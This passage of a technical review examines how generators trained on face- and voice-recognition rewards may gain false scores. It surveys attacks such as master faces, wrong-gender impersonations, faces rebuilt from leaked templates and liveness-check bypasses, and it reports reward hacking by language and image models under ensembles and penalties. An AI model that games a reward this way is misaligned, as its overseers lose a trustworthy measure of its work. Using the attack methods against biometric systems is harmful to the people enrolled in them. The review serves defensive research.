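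Where the changes fall may be part of the explanation. According to Deb and colleagues, AdvFaces learns to alter the parts of the face that matter for recognition, while the other attacks spread their changes over the whole picture. AdvFaces also trains against a second network, which is trained to distinguish altered photographs from real ones. Training for realism did not prevent transfer and may have helped it by steering the attack away from patterns that only FaceNet responds to. The two attacks also differ in other ways, so comparing them can't establish the cause.

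How well an attack transfers also depends heavily on which recognizer judges it. *Adv-TGD* (2026) reports that an older impersonation attack on FFHQ photographs succeeded 63.91% of the time on the recognizer IRSE50 but only 14.28% of the time on FaceNet. The two recognizers accepted almost the same share of unaltered photographs, 2.20% and 2.10%, so a stricter threshold is unlikely to explain the difference. A developer who used IRSE50 as the only held-out judge would miss a problem that FaceNet might reveal.

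Attackers also train against several recognizers together, as both Huang and *Adv-TGD* do, because changes that affect all of them are more likely to affect a recognizer that wasn't used in training. Similarly, averaging an identity reward over several recognizers should reduce the reward for features specific to one of them, but the false gains that remain could be the ones most likely to pass a check with a held-out recognizer.

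### Realistic faces of the wrong person

In Tang and colleagues' experiment, FaceNet still matched faces after their gender had changed. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) found in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* that newer recognizers make the same mistake. Starting from a photograph of a person, the researchers generated a face of a different gender or race that a recognizer was still meant to accept as that person.

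Kim and colleagues tested these faces on Amazon's commercial face comparison service, using an older generator and a newer one that produces sharper faces. In one setting, the attacker had only their own recognizer. In the other, they could also get similarity scores from the service. An attack succeeded only if the face matched at the service's default threshold and had the intended gender. In the table, LFW is Labeled Faces in the Wild, and FairFace is a collection balanced across demographic groups.

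| Setting | LFW, male face generated | LFW, female face generated | FairFace, male face generated | FairFace, female face generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scores, older generator | 47.96% | 23.80% | 0.01% | 0% |
| Scores, older generator | 91.45% | 86.46% | 93.87% | 91.00% |
| Scores, newer generator | 79.55% | 66.62% | 84.46% | 71.23% |

Attacks succeeded far more often when they could use the service's scores, especially on FairFace, where transfer alone almost never worked. Reward training has at least this much access, because it scores every sample with the recognizer itself.

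These results are also relevant to image priors because both generators produce only faces. The newer generator lowered the success rate by 9 to 20 points, but the rate stayed above 66%. A prior for realistic faces can therefore reduce false matches but falls far short of eliminating them.

Kim and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. They argue that faces with a shared attribute, such as being male, spread over many directions of the embedding space. Suppose those faces fill k of its d dimensions. For a randomly chosen target embedding u, let v be the closest embedding among them. Then, on average,

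cos²(u, v) = k/d

With k = 128 and d = 512, the average squared cosine is 0.25, or a cosine of about 0.5. Many recognizers set their threshold for accepting a pair at 0.34 or lower. By this argument, nearly everybody has a possible match of the wrong gender that scores well above the threshold. The argument assumes that the faces fill the 128 dimensions, which Kim and colleagues support with examples but do not prove.

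The results depend heavily on the threshold. At the much stricter setting Amazon recommends for police use, the highest rate in these gender tests was 13.70%. Most of the generated faces passed at the looser threshold but fell well short of a very strong match. It is unclear what such faces would look like if an optimizer kept raising their scores, as training on an identity reward would.

An automatic classifier decided whether each face had the intended gender, and no one checked whether the faces looked like the targets. Some may resemble the target as a sibling would, so the success rates are an upper limit on how often the service accepted a face with no likeness to the target.

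### One sample that matches many people

The same low thresholds allow one picture to match several people. If the embeddings of n people are at right angles to each other, as those of strangers roughly are, the direction midway between them has a cosine similarity of 1/√n with each, or 0.71 for two people. At the ArcFace threshold of 0.28 used by Deb and colleagues, a single embedding could match up to twelve people.

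Huang's AdvFaceGAN alters a photograph of one person until a recognizer also accepts it as another person, while keeping the picture visually close to the original. On a version of FaceNet with a match threshold of 0.421, the altered pictures had an average similarity of 0.52 to the first person and 0.51 to the second. They matched the second person in 70.57% of cases and both people in 43.92%. FaceNet appears to have been among the recognizers used in training, so these figures probably overstate how well the attack works. Even so, a high identity score for one person evidently doesn't rule out a high score for someone else.

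A "master" sample is meant to match many people, including people the attacker knows nothing about. The idea began with fingerprints. Bontrager, Roy and colleagues (2017), in *DeepMasterPrints*, searched a fingerprint generator for prints that a commercial matcher would match to as many people as possible. They used partial prints because the small sensors on phones capture only part of a finger. At a false match rate of 0.1%, their best single print matched 22.50% of people whose prints were not used in the search.

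Chance explains a small part of this. Each person in the test had twelve stored partial prints, and one match was enough, so an ordinary stranger's print could match up to about 1.2% of people. The master print matched roughly 19 times as many. On two matchers that the search had not used, the same kind of print matched 2.78% and 3.61% of people, two to three times the chance rate, so most, but not all, of the advantage was specific to the matcher used in the search.

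Bontrager and colleagues also noticed that generated prints had twice the false match rate of real prints, even before any search. They suggest that generated prints show common features more often than real ones. A threshold calibrated on real samples may therefore be too lenient for generated samples, even unoptimized ones. For judging an identity reward, the same generator without it is a better baseline than photographs of real strangers.

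*Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution* (Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf, 2021) did the same for faces. With three recognizers of the time, fewer than ten generated faces matched more than 40% of the people in Labeled Faces in the Wild. In some cases one face matched over 20%. That would be impossible if everyone's embedding were at right angles to everyone else's, because one face could then match at most twelve people, or 0.2% of the collection. The recognizers must have placed many people close together.

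One of their side experiments shows how much depends on turning an embedding into a picture. For one recognizer, they found nine points in the embedding space that together lay close enough to match 91.63% of the people. When they trained a network to turn those points into images, only two of the nine images registered as faces, and none matched more than about 2% of people. The recognizer would have scored those points very highly, but this network could not produce images that corresponded to them.

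Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues (2022), in *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks*, tested published master faces on six newer recognizers. The faces matched between 0.01% and 0.31% of people at a false match rate of 0.1%, compared with the 17% to 22% that Shmelkin and colleagues had reported for people not used in the search. The master faces' scores were similar to those of ordinary strangers, even on photographs that had helped to create them. Terhörst and colleagues conclude that the attack exploits regions where one particular recognizer separates people poorly. They note that the master faces mostly showed very old or very young people, which fits that explanation.

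*Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* (2022) extended the method to newer recognizers, a more racially diverse collection and 3D faces. But it generated new master faces for those recognizers, so it doesn't contradict the finding that the old ones failed to transfer.

The most recent work gives some reason to take the threat seriously again. Paik and Hwang (2026), in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, studied an attacker who knows nothing about the enrolled people but can buy access to the commercial service that the target system uses. Within 30 tries, their master faces matched up to 9.5 times as many people as random faces did, though the rates behind that highest ratio were only 0.076% and 0.008%. The next table gives the share of people matched by at least one of 30 faces, at a false match rate of one in 10,000.

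| Recognizer attacked | Random real faces | Master faces made on another recognizer | Master faces made for this recognizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElasticFace | 0.325% | 1.183% | 1.685% |
| Amazon's service | 0.294% | 0.468% | 0.817% |

Some of the advantage now transfers, unlike what Terhörst and colleagues found for earlier master faces. The absolute rates are still low, so the threat to any one person is modest.

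The master faces made for Amazon's service look like white men, yet they match women and people who are not white, even though no human viewer would see a likeness. Paik and Hwang point out that the people a master face matches are those close to it in the embedding space, not in the pixels.

### Faces rebuilt from stored templates

Biometric systems often store embeddings, which the field calls templates, instead of photographs. If a template leaks, an attacker can search for a face with a similar embedding. This search is more like optimizing for an identity reward than most attacks are, because the attacker doesn't need to preserve the look of an existing face and would accept a true likeness.

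Dong, Miao and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstruct Face from Features Using GAN Generator as a Distribution Constraint*, assumed an attacker who holds one leaked template and can run the recognizer that made it, but can't see its internal workings. Using a generator of realistic faces as the image prior, they rebuilt the faces of 50 people from Labeled Faces in the Wild and submitted them to that recognizer and to two others with different architectures. All figures below are for a false accept rate of 0.1%.

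| Recognizer that judges | Rebuilt face accepted against the same photograph | Rebuilt face accepted against another photograph of the person | Two real photographs of one person accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one that made the template | 98.00% | 29.37% | 50.28% |
| Second recognizer | 40.00% | 26.43% | 97.76% |
| Third recognizer | 38.00% | 25.32% | 98.12% |

The recognizer that made the template matched rebuilt faces to the original photograph nearly twice as often as it would match a second real photograph of the person. As with InSwapper's face swaps, likeness alone can't explain that. The other two recognizers matched rebuilt faces far less often than real photographs.

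Part of the fall from 98% to about 40% therefore reflects features specific to the first recognizer. But the rebuilt face also kept some more general features. A different recognizer accepted it against a different photograph of the same person about a quarter of the time, roughly 250 times as often as it would accept a stranger. It is less certain that these features amount to likeness, because all three recognizers were trained on the same collection of photographs and may share features that people can't see.

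The fall was steeper on photographs from a second collection, colorFERET, where the rate against the same photograph went from 76% on the first recognizer to 8% and 22% on the others. The samples are small, and the first recognizer was poor, accepting only half of the real pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild.

Some of the published faces look very much like the target, but in the failed examples the search turned an adult into a baby or drifted towards a woman's face. Dong and colleagues attribute these failures to the generator's training data, which may be unbalanced.

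### The right person but not a genuine sample

A face recognition system can also admit the wrong person even when it correctly identifies the face in a picture. In a presentation attack, an impostor holds up a printed photograph of the target, replays a video on a phone or wears a silicone mask. A good photograph is a true likeness, so people would identify the face the same way the recognizer does. The attack works because the identity score doesn't measure whether the target is in front of the camera.

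Systems therefore use a separate detector to check that a sample is genuine. The ASVspoof challenges also treat the detection of synthetic and replayed voices as a separate task, and they include types of attack that are absent from the training data.

Dong and colleagues submitted 150 of their rebuilt faces to three commercial services that check a single picture for signs of a live person. Every face was synthetic, so none should have passed, but the services passed 133, 93 and 147 of them. They passed 0, 71 and 0 of 150 blurrier faces made with an older reconstruction method. Yet the blurrier faces had matched other photographs of the target more often, 53.91% of the time compared with 29.37%. The two methods were tested on different recognizers, which weakens the comparison, but it suggests that looking genuine and matching the right person can vary separately. These results are from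 2022 and cover only checks on one still picture, so they don't measure how current detectors perform.

Conversely, a recognizer can match two faces that anybody would see as different people. Kim and colleagues generated faces from their own selfies, used them as profile pictures on dating apps and then went through the apps' live verification themselves. Some of the accounts received a verified badge even though the profile picture showed a face of another gender.

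A generator's output therefore needs separate tests for realism and likeness. A cloned voice may be very close to the target speaker's, but a bank would still consider it a spoof. A voice that passes every synthetic-speech detector may not resemble any particular person's.

### Attackers and reward training compared

Attack success rates can't be used directly as an estimate of how much of an identity reward's gain is false, because some differences between attacking a recognition model and using it as a reward would make the estimate too high, and others would make it too low.

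| | Attacker | Reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | A false match | A likeness, measured only by the match |
| Visible change | Often kept small, so that the picture still looks like the attacker | Free, and usually the whole purpose |
| Tries | Often only a few on the target system | Thousands of scored samples |
| Access to the recognizer | Often none, or scores only | Exact scores, and often gradients |

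The limit on visible change is probably the most important difference. It forces an attacker to look for features that people don't notice, because visible likeness to the target would give the attack away. When Huang removed the penalty for changing the picture, the generator replaced the original face with the target's. This is encouraging for identity rewards, since it suggests that a generator will use visible features when nothing prevents it. But this generator received a photograph of the target as input, so it could easily copy the face. The result is better evidence about copying than about whether a generator would learn to show the person in a new pose.

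Reward training is far better placed than most attackers to find an adversarial feature that a generator can easily produce, if one exists, because it gets more tries and more access to the recognizer. Paik and Hwang allowed their attacker 30 attempts on the target system. In their short training run for video, Shen and colleagues scored 6,400 videos and used a gradient from ArcFace for each.

An optimizer raises the score whatever its developer intends, and an attacker and a face-swap developer can use the same identity loss, so the difference in intent matters less than it may seem. A face swapper is partly in the attacker's position if its other losses strongly preserve the face shape in the target picture. InSwapper, which tends to keep the target's jawline, may be an example.

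AdvFaces also shows that a trained network can make adversarial changes to new faces in a single pass, without a separate search for each picture. Reward training likewise changes a generator's parameters, so the generator could learn to raise the recognition score without improving likeness, and do so for every person it is asked to show. It is not known whether this has happened in any published generator.

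## Safeguards and how well they hold

Developers can try to prevent false gains by changing the recognizer, adding other scores to the reward, or limiting how far training goes. Most published tests of these safeguards come from related problems, such as chatbots, picture quality and speech quality, so they are better evidence of how a kind of safeguard fails than of how much likeness it would protect.

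### Adversarial training of recognizers

Adversarial training, which adds deliberately altered samples to a recognizer's training data, is meant to reduce its reliance on features that people cannot see, including those that many recognizers share. If a faint pattern no longer changes the score, a generator gets no extra reward for producing it. The method does not address copied hair and lighting, because they are visible and survive small alterations.

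Defences against adversarial attacks often reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs. *RobFR* (2020), a benchmark of defences for face recognition, found adversarial training the most robust method it tested, but also found that it lowered accuracy and required a lot of computation. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (2026) describes the same trade-off, attributes it to distortions in the embedding space, and lists newer methods that lose less accuracy.

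Adversarial training can make face verification more robust without reducing its accuracy on ordinary photographs. *Robust Face Verification via Disentangled Representations* (2020) measures performance by the chance that two images of the same person score higher than two images of different people, where guessing gives 0.5. Adversarial training raised this from 0.590 to 0.868 under an attack using eyeglasses, while the figure for ordinary photographs stayed almost the same (0.977 and 0.978).

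A generator in reward training can also change a face in plausible, visible ways. Training a recognizer against noise or patches may not cover these changes. *StyleAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence designed for them, which trains the recognizer on ordinary photographs, on faces that a generator has edited slightly to lower the identity score, and on edited faces with faint noise added. The edits alter attributes such as age, pose and lighting.

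The test covered two recognizers and used 216 pairs of photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, each pair showing one person. The undefended version of one recognizer, RepVGG, matched 99.1% of the ordinary pairs but only 40.5% after the strongest edits. The defended version matched 99.5% and 54.3%. The rise on ordinary photographs is a single pair, and with scores this close to 100% the test could easily miss a modest loss of accuracy. On a second collection the defence helped less. The other recognizer, ResNet, rose only from 34.6% to 35.3% under the strongest edits.

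These results are hard to apply to identity rewards for two reasons. First, people also became much worse at matching the most heavily edited faces, so some of the recognizer's rejections may have been correct. Second, the attack is designed to avoid recognition, whereas a false gain in reward is closer to impersonation. A recognizer might become more tolerant of edits partly by accepting more lookalikes, and a test that attacks only same-person pairs would not reveal this.

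In a more relevant test, Kim and colleagues tried their generated faces, meant to pass as somebody else, on several robust recognizers. Some adversarially trained recognizers resisted the faces, but at least one robust model accepted them. All of this evidence comes from faces, so we can infer little from it about speaker recognizers.

### Several recognizers instead of one

Averaging the scores of several recognizers, called an ensemble, targets features specific to one of them. Suppose each recognizer's error has a part that all of them share, with variance B, and an independent part with variance E. The error of an average over n recognizers then has variance

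B + E/n

Averaging the scores of several recognizers reduces only the errors they don't share. In the earlier example of a recognizer whose errors vary as much as likeness does, half of each increase in the score is real likeness. If the recognizers share half of that error variance, averaging four of them raises the real portion to 62%, and adding more can't raise it above 67%.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a similar result for reward training. If the reward models in an ensemble are unbiased, the outcome approaches the best achievable one as the number of models, n, grows, and the shortfall shrinks like 1/√n. If the models share a bias, training converges on whatever their biased average scores highly.

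The most detailed experiments are on language models. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five networks from different random starting points and trained five reward models from each. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two models from different networks each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time, and this kind of disagreement makes an ensemble useful.

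In one summarization experiment, reward models chose the best of several candidate summaries, and a larger reward model compared that choice with an unselected summary. The choice won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that started from the same pretrained network, and 90% with five that started from different ones. Varying only the last stage of training gave less than half of the gain from using five models. Face recognizers that start from the same pretrained weights would probably make a weak ensemble for the same reason.

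Ensembles did not stop reward hacking. After training on an ensemble, a chatbot wrote about half of its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists. Summaries became twice as long. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement between the models made little difference overall, and it can't help when every model rewards the same flaw. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the outputs so far from familiar data that all the reward models make the same mistake.

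*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports the same failure on school mathematics problems, where the right answers are known. The reward curve was smoother with several evaluators than with one, but accuracy still rose at first and then fell while the reward kept rising.

Speaker recognizers share weaknesses too. *AdvSV* (2023) reports attacks in which audio optimized against three recognizers was played to a fourth. The audio fooled the fourth 86.0% of the time when it was RawNet and 62.3% when it was ECAPA. The best attacks optimized against only one other recognizer succeeded 54.9% and 49.1% of the time, respectively. A generator trained with an ensemble reward is in much the same position as this attacker.

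### Mixing different kinds of reward

Developers can also combine scores that measure different things, hoping that an output that exploits one will score badly on another. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) tested this on image generators in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. They trained with HPS (a model of human preference), an object detector, or a model that checks whether the picture fits the prompt, and also with HPS and the detector together.

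Each reward mostly improved its own measure and closely related ones. HPS led to garish colours, and the detector led to simple scenes built around a few objects. Training on both was steadier, but the colours were still too strong. Under every reward, including the combined one, the generators produced duplicated limbs, bent rackets and merged bodies.

To find out why, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of pictures, each with one clean picture and one containing such a fault. Eight existing rewards scored the clean one higher in 39% to 68% of pairs, counting a tie as half. Guessing would give 50%. Adding more of these rewards could therefore do little to reduce these faults.

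They then built ArtifactReward, a multimodal model with a prompt tuned to detect faults, which scored 80% on the same test. For the larger of their two generators, GPT-4o rated the realism of the pictures at 0.547 before training, 0.475 after training on HPS alone, 0.570 with HPS and the detector, and 0.647 when ArtifactReward was added to both. Adding a reward for a fault that the others miss seems to work better than adding another general one, but somebody has to notice the fault first, which is much harder when it is a pattern people can't see.

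A mixture of rewards did better in speech. In *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards*, Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues (2026) trained a speech generator on various automatic quality scores while keeping the voice fixed. The mixture gave equal weight to word accuracy and two quality scores, Distill-MOS and UTMOSv2. The researchers judged the results with a held-out quality score and a rating based on 30 listeners' choices between pairs of recordings.

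| Reward | Held-out score | Listeners' rating |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 4.51 | 2098 |
| SCOREQ | 1.26 | 1675 |
| UTMOSv2 | 4.30 | 1915 |
| Distill-MOS | 4.48 | 2115 |
| Equal mixture | 4.56 | 2125 |

Training on SCOREQ brought that score close to its maximum while the speech degenerated into padding. Training on the mixture of rewards avoided this, but each rating is uncertain by about 100 points, so the listener ratings show no clear improvement over the untrained generator. Asonitis and colleagues excluded scores that had collapsed when used alone from the mixture, and Distill-MOS did no harm when used alone. The result therefore supports mixing rewards that are already fairly safe, but it doesn't show that mixing makes unsafe rewards safe.

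Word accuracy probably helped because padding can't inflate it. AuK's speaker reward relies on the same check, but there is no equally reliable check for likeness.

### Judges of realism

A model that scores realism is meant to penalize visible damage and outputs that don't resemble any real photograph or recording. If its weights stay fixed, a generator can learn to exploit it too, so some developers keep training the realism model.

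In *DiffusionReward*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) updated the reward model while training a face restoration model. They first trained the reward model to score better-looking faces higher, and its preferences matched human choices on 87.8% of 360 pairs. Then, at regular intervals, they trained it to score the original photographs above some of the restorer's latest outputs. Any flaw that had begun to raise the restorer's reward would then start to lower it.

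Without these updates, the restorer added acne-like marks to faces, presumably because skin detail raised the reward. With them, the marks disappeared, and an automatic picture-quality score rose from 71.12 to 74.82. The average error in facial landmark positions hardly changed, at 1.88 and 1.86. The updates seem to have improved the skin much more than the shape of the face. This makes sense because the reward model is given a picture and a written description, and does not compare the face with the person's real face.

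Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, applied a similar idea to general image generation. Their reward model was PickScore, a human-preference model. When the generator's pictures began to score higher on average than a set of reference pictures, the researchers retrained PickScore to distinguish generated pictures from references. An output that scores higher than the references is a useful warning sign, as is a face swap that scores higher than a real photograph of the person.

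The average PickScore was 21.70 before training, 22.82 after ordinary reward training and 22.78 after training with the updated reward. Although the two trained versions scored almost the same, twelve expert raters preferred the updated version's pictures for quality in 70% of comparisons. Even so, Mao and colleagues found that training on PickScore tended to lower image quality somewhat compared with the untrained generator.

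Another image generator, Qwen-Image, made the reference pictures that served as the standard of quality. This type of reward trains a generator to resemble its references, so it would pass on any faults they have. For identity, real photographs of the same person would be a better choice, provided they vary enough to discourage copying.

A realism judge, like a liveness check in a biometric system, can't tell when a convincing picture shows the wrong person. Realism still matters for identity rewards, though. When ALADDIN's developers weakened their realism judge, the held-out identity score rose as the pictures got worse.

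### Limits on optimization

KL penalties, early stopping and small reward weights all restrict how far a generator moves, without regard to what kind of feature is raising the score. With a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal result of training is

p(x) ∝ p₀(x) · e^(w·R(x)/β)

where p₀(x) is how often the original generator produces output x, R(x) is its reward and w is the weight of that reward. Only the ratio w/β matters, so halving the reward weight has the same effect as doubling the penalty.

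The formula gives real and false gains in score the same weight. It also suggests why a penalty can fail abruptly. For example, one output might be a million times rarer than another under the original generator but score 0.3 higher because of an adversarial feature. With w = 1 and β = 0.1, the rarer output becomes only about 20 times more likely relative to the common one. At any β below about 0.022, it becomes the more common of the two. This may partly explain why hacked videos rose from 10% to 52% when IPRO's developers made their penalty ten times weaker.

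A penalty strong enough to be safe can remove most of the gain. When Mao and colleagues added one to ordinary reward training, the average PickScore rose only to 21.84, an improvement about an eighth as large as without the penalty. In speech, a penalty gave no protection when Asonitis and colleagues repeated their SCOREQ run with one. The held-out score still fell from 4.51 to 1.23. Other penalty strengths might have worked better, but a developer needs a trustworthy way to judge the results to find them.

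*RewardFlow* (Susladkar, Jang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of tether for image editing, which pulls each result towards the source picture instead of the generator's usual output. Removing it lowered a measure of closeness to that picture from 32.09 to 29.98, which is unsurprising because the tether enforces closeness. The edits also matched the instructions slightly less well without it, which is better evidence that it helps. In identity-preserving generation, however, such a tether could encourage copying of the reference photograph, which IPRO tried to avoid by using a pool of frames from a real video.

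Early stopping is useful because real gains often come first, as they did in the mathematics experiments, but it is hard to know when to stop. Asonitis and colleagues evaluated each speech generator when its own reward peaked, and by then the SCOREQ generator was already producing padding. A yes-or-no reward such as FlexiVoice's has a natural stopping point, but only for samples that pass.

### Testing a safeguard against an optimizer that adapts

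Many published defences against adversarial examples stopped only the fixed attacks used to test them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, and Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, often broke these defences with adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence and optimizes against it. Researchers now expect defences to be tested this way.

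A defense can look much stronger than it is when tested on pictures prepared against a different recognizer. Under one strong attack, the undefended RepVGG recognizer trained by Shapira and colleagues matched 38.0% of same-person pairs. The defended version matched 88.9% when the attacker had prepared the pictures against the undefended one, but only 50.0% when the attacker optimized against the defended recognizer itself, which is less than a quarter of the apparent improvement. The lower figure is the relevant one for reward training, which optimizes against the same recognizer that gives the reward.

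How well a defence works can also depend on the type of attack. One method that cleans up pictures before recognition improved accuracy by up to 36.6 points against an attack that leaves faint noise, but reduced it by up to 6 points against the attack that makes only visible edits.

Safeguards that are part of the reward, such as the ensembles, the speech mixture and IPRO's penalty, get some adaptive testing during training because the generator optimizes against the whole reward. But an ordinary training run is a fairly weak test. IPRO trained for 100 steps and the speech generators for 300, whereas the ensemble in the mathematics experiments failed only late in training. A single optimizer may also be too weak to expose a problem, as the adapted inversion attacks on defended classifiers showed.

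A reward model that is updated during training is harder to test because it changes in response to the generator. Its final version has learned to reject the flaws of one generator in one run, and a new generator trained against that frozen version might produce flaws that it does not reject.

A demanding test of an identity reward would train well past the usual stopping point, use gradients as well as sampled scores, and have people judge likeness along the way. There seems to be no such published test. IPRO's comparison of penalty strengths comes closest, but it used only one optimizer and used Gemini to check for stiff or distorted faces, not for the wrong person.

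### When a judge becomes a reward

A recognizer can help in training or in evaluation, but it can't do both well in the same project. Suppose a held-out recognizer's score is the sum of the output's real likeness, an error it shares with the training recognizer and an error of its own. Training on the training recognizer alone may raise the first two parts, but it doesn't reward an increase in the third. If the developer adds the held-out recognizer to the reward, training also favours outputs that increase the third part, so a higher score no longer helps show how much of the gain is real likeness.

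Selection alone causes a milder version of this effect. If 20 saved versions of a generator are equally good, and their measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.02, the version with the highest score will look about 0.037 better than it is, on average. Scoring that version again on new people and prompts removes this error, but not any bias the judge has towards a certain kind of output.

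A judge kept out of the reward can still lose much of its value if it was trained on the same data as the reward. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their chatbots and summarizers with a reward model trained on the same preference data as the training rewards, and with a separate language model not trained on those data. The separate model detected more reward hacking.

Once a developer adds a recognizer to the ensemble, it can no longer be used to check the result. The same applies to specialized detectors. ArtifactReward's 80% accuracy was measured on pictures collected before any generator had trained against it, and it could be much lower on pictures from a generator that has.

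A generator could still learn to exploit the errors of a recognizer trained on human judgments. The version of ArcFace that Kumagai and colleagues trained on people's choices would probably be a better reward than the original, because it agrees with people far more often, but it would still make errors. The developer would need people to judge the new outputs to find out whether the generator had exploited those errors.
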